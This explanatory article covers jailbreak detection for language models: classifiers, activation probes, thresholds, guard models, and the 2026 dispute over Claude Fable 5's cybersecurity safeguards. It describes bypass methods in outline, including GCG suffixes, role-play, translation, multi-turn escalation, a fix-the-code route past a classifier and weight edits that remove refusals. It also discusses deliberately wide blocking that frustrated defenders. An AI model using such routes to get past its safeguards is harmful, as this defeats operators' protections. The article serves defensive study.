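# Jailbreak detection: checking the prompt, the response or the model's internal state

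## What a jailbreak detector can observe

Jailbreak detection means checking for attempts to get round a language model's safety training. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text (the prompt) and writes text in return (the response). Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to comply anyway. A detector is a separate check, often a second, smaller model, that flags signs of a jailbreak so that the operator can block the exchange, check it more carefully or keep it for review.

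Jailbreak detectors differ in what they read and in when they read it during the exchange. People usually sort them by whether they check the prompt, the response or the model's internal state, which combines the two choices. Separating these choices requires some knowledge of what a model computes between receiving a prompt and finishing a response.

### From prompt to response

Suppose a company deploys a model, forbids it to explain how to make lemonade, and trains it to refuse such requests. A user types "How do I make lemonade?"

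Software first cuts this question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there might be seven, with "lemonade" split in two and the question mark counted separately. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and then revises that list in a series of layers. These lists are the activations, and together they make up the model's internal state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

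$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the list for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The attention step, Attn, brings in information from that token and all the tokens before it. The MLP step, a small neural network, then processes the token's own list. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token using those probabilities. The software adds this token to the text, the model computes activations for it, and the cycle repeats until the response is complete.

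Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations don't depend on anything that comes later. At the last token of the lemonade question, the model has not yet written any of the answer. But the activations there determine how probable each possible first word is, so they may well contain signs of whether a recipe or a refusal is coming.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, which produces about 188,000 of these numbers for every token. Ordinarily nobody looks at them. Anthropic explains that they are intermediate results, which the model uses once and the system then discards.

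### Refusal training and how it fails

A model trained only to continue text will continue a dangerous text as readily as any other. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

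Fine-tuning makes a refusal the most likely continuation after certain prompts, rather than adding a separate check that every request must pass. In 13 openly available chat models, Arditi and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single direction in the activations, meaning one pattern across the numbers that make up the model's internal state. Erasing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal. On either account, refusal depends on the internal state that a prompt produces, and rewording the prompt can change that state.

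A prompt's wording can make a model more likely to refuse as well as less likely. In preliminary experiments reported in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) asked a Claude model a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, with the key word spelled out letter by letter. The model refused and implied that the user wanted to build one, but it answered helpfully when the question was spelled normally. The opening words of the refusal pushed the model to keep refusing, just as the opening of a compliant answer had pushed it to keep complying in an earlier case.

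Jailbreaks exploit the failures in which a model complies when it should refuse, and they vary widely in how much they unblock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only borderline behaviour that is unlikely to do harm, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. For the lemonade ban, a narrow jailbreak might extract only the right amount of sugar, while a universal one would work on most lemonade questions, from choosing the lemons to bottling the drink.

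*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why universal jailbreaks worry developers most. Its concern is the non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process. That person needs detailed help at nearly every step but cannot check whether it is correct. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten, or that yields vague answers, is of little use to them. A universal jailbreak in effect gives them the model without its safeguards.

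There is no agreed definition of a universal jailbreak, so a report that testers found none is hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test questions in a domain. When Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of their final system, they mean that no attack answered all eight of their target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. An attack that answered seven of the eight would not count as universal under their definition, though it might well under the 75% rule.

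### Why developers add detectors

Refusal training works on plain requests, but some models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. For almost every chemistry and explosives question that Timm and colleagues asked without a jailbreak, every model they tested declined to help. In July 2026 the same team ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, against current models from four companies. They found 63 universal jailbreaks in the random set and 385 in the chosen set against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The team found none against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The team did not test attacks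 that adapt to the target's replies, which are often the most effective against well-defended models.

These figures describe each company's whole system, including refusal training and any checks around the model, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to detectors. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of detectors more directly. They tested a model on jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons information, with and without classifiers checking its inputs and outputs. Classifiers are models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Adding them raised the share of attempts refused from 14% to over 95%.

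Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, turn to monitoring because they consider current training methods not robust enough to close this gap by themselves. Developers can also change a detector without changing the model. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way of getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but within about two weeks it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more ordinary coding requests. Separate safeguards make it much easier to sell the same underlying model in two versions, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer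 and is for a small number of trusted organisations.

A detector makes jailbreaking harder, because an attacker has to find an input that gets past both the model's training and the detector and still produces a useful answer. The detector can still fail, since it is often a language model with weaknesses of its own, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

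### What a detector reads, and when it reads it

A detector can read text or the model's activations, which are lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful.

When a detector reads is a separate choice. Before the answer begins, only the prompt exists. During the answer, a detector can check the response as it is generated and stop it partway. Sharma and colleagues built a response classifier that does this at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the full response will be harmful. Stopping in time also depends partly on the surrounding software. In their first round of testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response. After the answer, a detector has the complete text, but if the user has already received it, the operator can only act on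 the account or learn from the case. Anthropic uses this kind of offline monitoring alongside its classifiers.

Crossing the two choices gives the following arrangement.

| Detector | Reads | When | What it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Text | Before the answer | The prompt |
| Response classifier | Text | During or after the answer | The answer so far, or all of it, without the prompt |
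| Exchange classifier | Text | During or after the answer | The prompt and the answer so far, or all of it |
| Probe on prompt tokens | Activations | Before the answer | The prompt |
| Probe during generation | Activations | During the answer | The prompt and the answer so far |

Choosing to read a model's internal state is separate from choosing how much of the exchange to read. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Google's Gemini read activations on the prompt alone, so they can't observe the response. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use to guard Claude runs at every token while the model is answering. The choice of how much to read also arises for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) extracts one refusal signal from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations across the whole reasoning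 trace.

A probe during generation is also more like an exchange classifier than a response classifier. Even if it reads only the activations on the answer's tokens, attention has already mixed information from the prompt into them. If such a probe beats a prompt classifier, the reason may be that reading activations helps, or simply that the probe had access to more of the exchange. A fair test of whether activations help would compare a probe on prompt tokens with a prompt classifier, or a probe during generation with an exchange classifier.

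A prompt classifier can flag the lemonade question, "How do I make lemonade?", before the model writes anything. A probe on prompt tokens can flag it at the same point, using the activations for those seven or so tokens. If the refusal training holds and the model replies that it cannot help, the response classifier receives a polite refusal and has nothing to flag, although the prompt classifier has already flagged the question. A check on the prompt therefore detects attempts whether or not they succeed, while a check on the response detects only the successful ones.

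Now suppose the training fails and the answer begins "Squeeze the juice of four lemons". The response classifier cannot distinguish a lemonade recipe from a lemon tart recipe until the answer reaches "stir in the sugar and top up with cold water". The exchange classifier receives the question along with the answer from the first word, and the probe during generation reads activations that reflect both. Because the request is undisguised, every placement eventually has enough information to detect it. The placements differ in how early they have that information. They may also differ in how readily they flag an innocent question about lemons, which depends on the threshold each operator sets.

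### Who can use each placement

Anyone who handles the text can check it without access to the model itself. This includes the company that runs the model, a business that builds a product on another company's model, and an employer that routes its staff's chatbot traffic through its own servers. Each can check only the text it handles, so the business and the employer cannot check the model's written reasoning if the provider withholds it. To stop an answer partway, a checker must also control its delivery to the user.

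Only whoever runs a model has access to its activations. A business that rents access to a model over the internet typically just sends and receives text, so it has to rely on the provider to run a probe. Probes appeal to providers because of their low cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra expense, whereas a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. However, a probe is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, while a text classifier can be moved to another model with little change.

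Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, which gives more people access to its activations but weakens the protection detectors provide. A company that hosts such a model for customers can use every detector placement in the table. But a detector can restrain only people who must use the model through someone else's system. A person who runs the model at home can leave the detectors out, and Arditi and colleagues found that a simple edit to an open model's weights also removes nearly all of its refusals. Timm and colleagues make the same distinction between hosted models, whose providers can add layers of defence, and open-weight models, whose users control the computation.

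## Deciding what to flag and how many errors to accept

An operator has to decide what a detector should flag before choosing where to place it. "Jailbreak detection" can mean detecting a harmful request, a manipulative prompt or a harmful answer. These often occur together, since a typical attacker disguises a harmful request with a manipulative prompt to get a harmful answer. But each can occur alone, and a detector built to find one may miss the others.

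### Harmful requests, manipulative prompts and harmful answers

A harmful request asks for something the developer has forbidden. Under the lemonade ban, a user who plainly asks for a recipe and is refused has made a harmful request, but has not tried a trick or received any help. A prompt classifier or a probe on prompt tokens is suited to detecting such requests. The operator may want to know about them even when the model refuses, since a user who keeps asking may be looking for a wording that works.

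A manipulative prompt uses wording meant to get round the model's training, whatever it asks for. Such a prompt can succeed without harming anyone. For example, some people use one to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. Anthropic doesn't try to stop this, since it publishes Claude's system prompts itself. A check on the prompt is also suited to detecting manipulative wording, but it needs different training data, with that wording around harmless questions as well as harmful ones. Otherwise it may learn only to recognise dangerous topics. A response classifier can't detect the wording because it never receives the prompt.

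An answer is harmful if it gives forbidden help, whatever led to it. Suppose lemonade recipes are forbidden, and a user asks what to do with leftover lemons on a hot day. If the model gives a full lemonade recipe, the answer is harmful even though the user didn't ask for lemonade or try to trick the model. Catching this requires a detector that covers the answer, such as a response classifier, an exchange classifier or a probe during generation.

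Testing a detector that reads only prompts can also require checking the responses. Kramár and colleagues tested such detectors by having a model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories, and they realised that a rewrite could remove the harm along with the suspicious wording. A detector that lets a harmless rewrite through has made no mistake, so they counted an attack as successful only if it got past the detector and produced a harmful response. A second model judged the harm by comparing the response with what a version of Gemini without safety training wrote when given the original request.

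### Error rates and thresholds

Many detectors, including probes, produce a score for each exchange, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags it. Two rates describe the resulting errors:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless exchanges flagged}}{\text{all harmless exchanges}} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful exchanges not flagged}}{\text{all harmful exchanges}}$$

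Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. To reduce both, the developer needs a better detector.

Both rates depend on what the detector is meant to flag. In the exchange about leftover lemons, the request is harmless but the answer is harmful. Flagging it is a correct detection if the target is harmful answers, but a false positive if the target is harmful requests. Two published error rates are comparable only if the testers labelled their examples by the same rule.

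A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A detector that misses 10% of the harmful exchanges flags 90 of them. The number of harmless exchanges it also flags depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
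|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | under 1% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

Suppose 100 of every million exchanges are harmful and a detector catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so about eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes. Catching every harmful exchange would add only ten correct flags, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 mistaken ones. If harmful exchanges were ten times rarer, the false positive rate would have to be ten times lower to keep the same share of correct flags.

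Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what a flag triggers. They are far too many if each one closes a user's account, but they may do little harm if each only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate check, as in a cascade. False alarms are also spread unevenly across users, which the overall rate doesn't show. A security engineer's ordinary questions look far more like attacks than a cook's do, so the engineer may get several false alarms a day on a service where most people never get one.

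### Putting a price on each kind of error

To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues do this with explicit weights for their Gemini probes. They measure the error rate on several sets of examples, multiply each rate by a weight and pick the threshold $\tau^*$ with the lowest weighted average:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \mathrm{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

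False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless requests that resemble attacks have a weight of 2. Such requests include asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or asking for a check of code for vulnerabilities during secure development. The team reasons that attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never get a false alarm, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

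The team set thresholds using only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affects how they rank finished detectors but not where they put the threshold. In effect, one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten percentage points of misses.

The choice of weights can change which threshold is better. Suppose a low threshold gives a 0.5% false positive rate on ordinary traffic and a 5% miss rate, while a high threshold gives 0.1% and 10%. If false positives have a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, the weighted sum is 50 for the low threshold and 55 for the high one, so the low threshold is better. If misses had a weight of 1, the sums would be 30 and 15, and the high threshold would be better. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which produced fewer false positives but extremely high miss rates, so they raised it to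 5. With the new weight, the miss rate of their chosen probe design on short attacks fell from about 17% to 9%, while its false positive rate on ordinary traffic rose from 0.2% to 0.7%.

In the service with a million exchanges, one missed attack counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms, even though the false positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. This is because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. At that base rate, one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 harmless exchanges, while ten percentage points of misses is 10 harmful ones.

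### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Weighting false alarms against missed jailbreaks settles how to trade one for the other only after people agree on what counts as an error. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that, and Anthropic took its two most capable released models offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. In a later post on these safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

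- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), are routine for security professionals but dangerous in the wrong hands.
- **Low-risk dual uses** lean towards defence, and include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities.

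The classifiers should block everything prohibited or high-risk. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic sets them to flag anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Anthropic calls these deliberate false positives the safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users. Security workers soon complained online that Fable 5 wouldn't do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

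Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the classifiers. Katie Moussouris describes their work in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the security company she runs. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

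Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and then with the Treasury secretary on June 11 (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding, and the agency said it was possible to strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

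The government focused on the fact that someone had got past the safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an administration official said no other model on the market matched Mythos's capability level. If so, the safeguards on Fable 5 were all that kept those abilities from the public, and even a small gap in them was cause for concern. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get through, foreign adversaries could too. Amazon's researchers documented the technique as a way to obtain information that an attacker could use.

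Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) focuses on what the answers contained. It describes the alleged jailbreak as essentially a request to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and says the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

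Moussouris focused on the request and thought the researchers had not bypassed anything, because defenders ask models to fix bugs and test the fixes every day. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy to use but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. The commentator thezvi also argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the system was working as intended.

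Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Its description of the results as routine defensive work is less convincing, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The same kind of code may count as both defensive work and exploit development. A script that checks whether a fix works may have to trigger the flaw, and an attacker could build on that script.

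Moussouris gives the most detailed outside account, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. She joined dozens of security experts in an open letter against the controls, and by her account the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found. The government's order gave no details of the threat. Nolan describes a news report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but there is no known evidence for this.

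The two sides also disagree about how the talks went. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, who refused, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denies this. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes spending hours trying to persuade Anthropic, while a company source describes a call giving it 90 minutes to take the models down. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current techniques.

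### Moving the safety margin

The government lifted the controls on June 30. The next day, Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's announcement gave no false positive rate for the new classifier, so outsiders can't work out how many legitimate coding requests it blocks for each attempt it stops. In a later post, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries keep working.

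A wide margin also makes minor jailbreaks more common. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, users can try to get past the block, and a success looks like a failed safeguard even though the answer is harmless. Fable 5's refusal to review the code probably came from the margin, since finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is a low-risk use on Anthropic's list.

Anthropic later narrowed the margin in another field. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, specified harmless uses in detail with the help of experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker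 model.

Since almost every biology question triggered the old classifier and few people ask how to make weapons, most of that reduction must be in false positives. A higher threshold could have produced the same drop, but with more misses. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones and still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic gives no miss rate before or after the change, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser standard for flagging.

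### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

A miss rate counts every missed exchange equally, even though one may reveal what any search engine would and another may reveal an unknown flaw in banking software. After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which it is working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four axes determine the level:

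- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

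Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and assign CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

Under this rule, the score depends on when reviewers assign it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have a high capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today the same behaviour would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

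Amazon's technique would also be a CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything Fable 5 did. If it gave access to abilities that only Mythos has, as officials feared, it would score much higher. The scale therefore makes part of the dispute testable, since testers can give the same tasks to other models. It also favours the position Anthropic took in June, because it rates a bypass that yields nothing new as merely informational, even if the bypass shows that a safeguard is weak. None of the four axes covers the false positives that a fix would cause, which were Moussouris's main objection to fixing this bypass.

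## Screening the prompt

A prompt classifier runs before the model writes anything, so when it blocks a prompt, there is no harmful answer to leak. It runs once per prompt, whereas a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it must keep updating its score. Like any text classifier, it needs no access to the model.

Most prompt classifiers add almost no delay, according to Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who timed a range of published detectors in *SoK*. Some even shorten the average response time, because the model spends no time answering blocked prompts. The same detector was always slower on the answer than on the prompt, since it had to wait for the model to finish. Operators can hide much of the remaining delay by running the classifier alongside the model and discarding the answer if the classifier flags the prompt.

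A prompt classifier's only input is the prompt, so even a very good one may miss a harmful request that looks harmless. How many recognizably harmful requests it catches depends heavily on how its developer built it.

### Word lists and perplexity filters

The simplest prompt classifier is a list of forbidden words or text patterns. Under the lemonade ban, it might flag any prompt containing "lemonade". The list takes almost no compute to check, and anyone can see why it flagged a prompt. But it blocks a question about the history of lemonade and misses one about a cold drink made from lemons, sugar and water.

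Early automated attacks gave developers something else to look for. In 2023 researchers published GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish, which a language model can measure. Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

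Here $p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and random characters have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against nine kinds of attack. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks, which use readable text such as role-play, translated questions or a conversation that escalates over several turns. A lower threshold would have caught more GCG prompts, but it would also have flagged more harmless but unusual text, such as computer code. Perplexity filters are now mainly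 of historical interest.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to detect harmful text. Meta's original Llama Guard is a version of its Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It labels text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gives the category of harm. Meta has since released Llama Guard 3 and 4, and Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard) have released similar models.

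Most guard models work by predicting the next token, like any other language model. Software places the user's prompt inside a template with a task description and an instruction to give a verdict. The probability the guard assigns to the "unsafe" token can then serve as its score. Some newer guards, such as GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Meta's Prompt Guard is much smaller, at 86 million parameters, and looks for manipulative wording.

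Wang and colleagues used several of these classifiers to screen prompts for Llama 3 8B, which has its own refusal training. The table gives averages over the nine attacks.

| Prompt classifier | Attacks that got past the classifier | Attacks that obtained harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
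| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

A prompt classifier adds protection only when it catches prompts that the model would have answered. Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attack prompts but lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Prompt Guard lowered it more, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from one attack method, which alters known jailbreak templates. Prompt Guard caught all of that method's prompts but missed 94% of the prompts from two other methods.

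The detectors were also weak in Bengali, where Llama Guard missed 95% of the harmful questions, WildGuard 80% and GuardReasoner 35%. GuardReasoner did better than the other two, but it was among the slowest detectors and used the most memory. Both GuardReasoner and WildGuard had comparatively high false positive rates.

### A model that reads the policy

A guard model learns its rules during training, so changing them usually means retraining it. The alternative is to give a model the written rules along with each text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two open-weight models made for this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. An operator supplies a policy, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks it. To change the rules, the operator only has to edit the policy.

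In OpenAI's hardest test, the model received several policies at once and had to apply all of them correctly to each text. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they came from. Learning to apply policies therefore helped a good deal, but both models still got at least one policy wrong on more than half the texts.

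OpenAI gives two reasons not to use such a model everywhere. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, particularly for complex risks, and reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI runs a similar model internally and uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which texts to send to it.

### Asking about the topic first

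OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous biology use this arrangement. The system card for GPT-5, the testing and safety document released with the model in August 2025, describes two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a dangerous category.

A prompt's topic is easier to detect than its harmfulness. Someone who disguises a request about growing a virus as a vaccine project hides the purpose, but the text is still obviously about biology. Since a false alarm in the first tier only triggers the second, OpenAI could tune the first tier to miss very little.

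The published figures reflect that choice. They are given as recall, the share of target cases that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%, so it missed 4% of biology conversations, and roughly a quarter of the conversations it passed on were about other topics. The reasoning model had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%, but it was tested on a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Because the two were tested on different sets, multiplying their recalls would not give the recall of the whole system.

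By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also using this design for cybersecurity. The first tier now combines text classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second tier. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It checks the generated response, so the design as a whole goes beyond screening prompts. A system that screens only prompts can still use the same order, checking the topic first and running the check for harm, which takes more compute, second.

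### Training a classifier from a written list

Anthropic also starts from written rules, which it calls a constitution, but it uses them to produce training data. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals or producing them at scale. A constitution for the lemonade ban might forbid recipes, sugar quantities and bottling advice, and permit lemon tarts, lemon trees and the history of lemonade.

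Sharma and colleagues found the permitted half essential for limiting false positives, since a classifier can easily learn to flag a whole field if all the training examples from that field are forbidden. Permitted and forbidden requests can be very similar. For example, Anthropic's published rules for Claude Fable 5 prohibit debugging malware but count reverse engineering it as benign. Both involve close study of malicious code, so a classifier needs plenty of examples of each to learn the difference.

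Training then goes as follows:

1. A language model writes requests covering every category in the constitution, and the category determines each request's label. The team uses a model without refusal training, because an ordinary one would decline to write many of the forbidden requests. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
2. The team rewrites these examples in varied forms. It translates them, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt, wraps them in known jailbreaks and combines these methods. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too. "How do I make lemonade?" is still forbidden in French.
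3. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and generates new attacks from the forbidden requests. Some are very long and some unfold over several turns.
4. The team adds a large pool of harmless queries, which it collects from contractors. These help to keep false positives down on the kinds of questions people really ask.
5. The team fine-tunes a language model to predict the right label for each prompt. It also trains the model to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, since someone reading only the answer might not understand it.
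6. The team sets the threshold using ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that produced refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Very few of these are likely to involve weapons, so this is close to a false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

Sharma and colleagues first tried giving a model instructions without fine-tuning it. They prefer fine-tuning because they can fix a weakness by adding examples of it, and because a specialised model can take less compute to run. When the rules change, they can edit the constitution and generate new training data. This is slower than editing a policy that the classifier reads with each prompt, but the fine-tuned classifier does not have to reason through the rules every time.

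The method depends on the range of the generated examples, because the classifier isn't trained on any kind of request that the generating model never produces. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced their prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, partly because attackers had learned to spread pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking prompt.

### What benchmark scores leave out

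Developers usually compare guard models by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*GLiGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores on five collections of prompts that many other developers also use. Scores on such benchmarks are often high. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 out of 100 across seven benchmarks for two sizes of its own prompt classifier.

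An F1 score depends on what share of the test prompts are harmful, and that share is far larger in benchmarks than in real traffic. On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, a classifier that misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 score of about 92 out of 100. On a service where 100 in every million prompts are harmful, the same classifier correctly flags 90 prompts per million and wrongly flags about 50,000, so its F1 score is about 0.4 out of 100.

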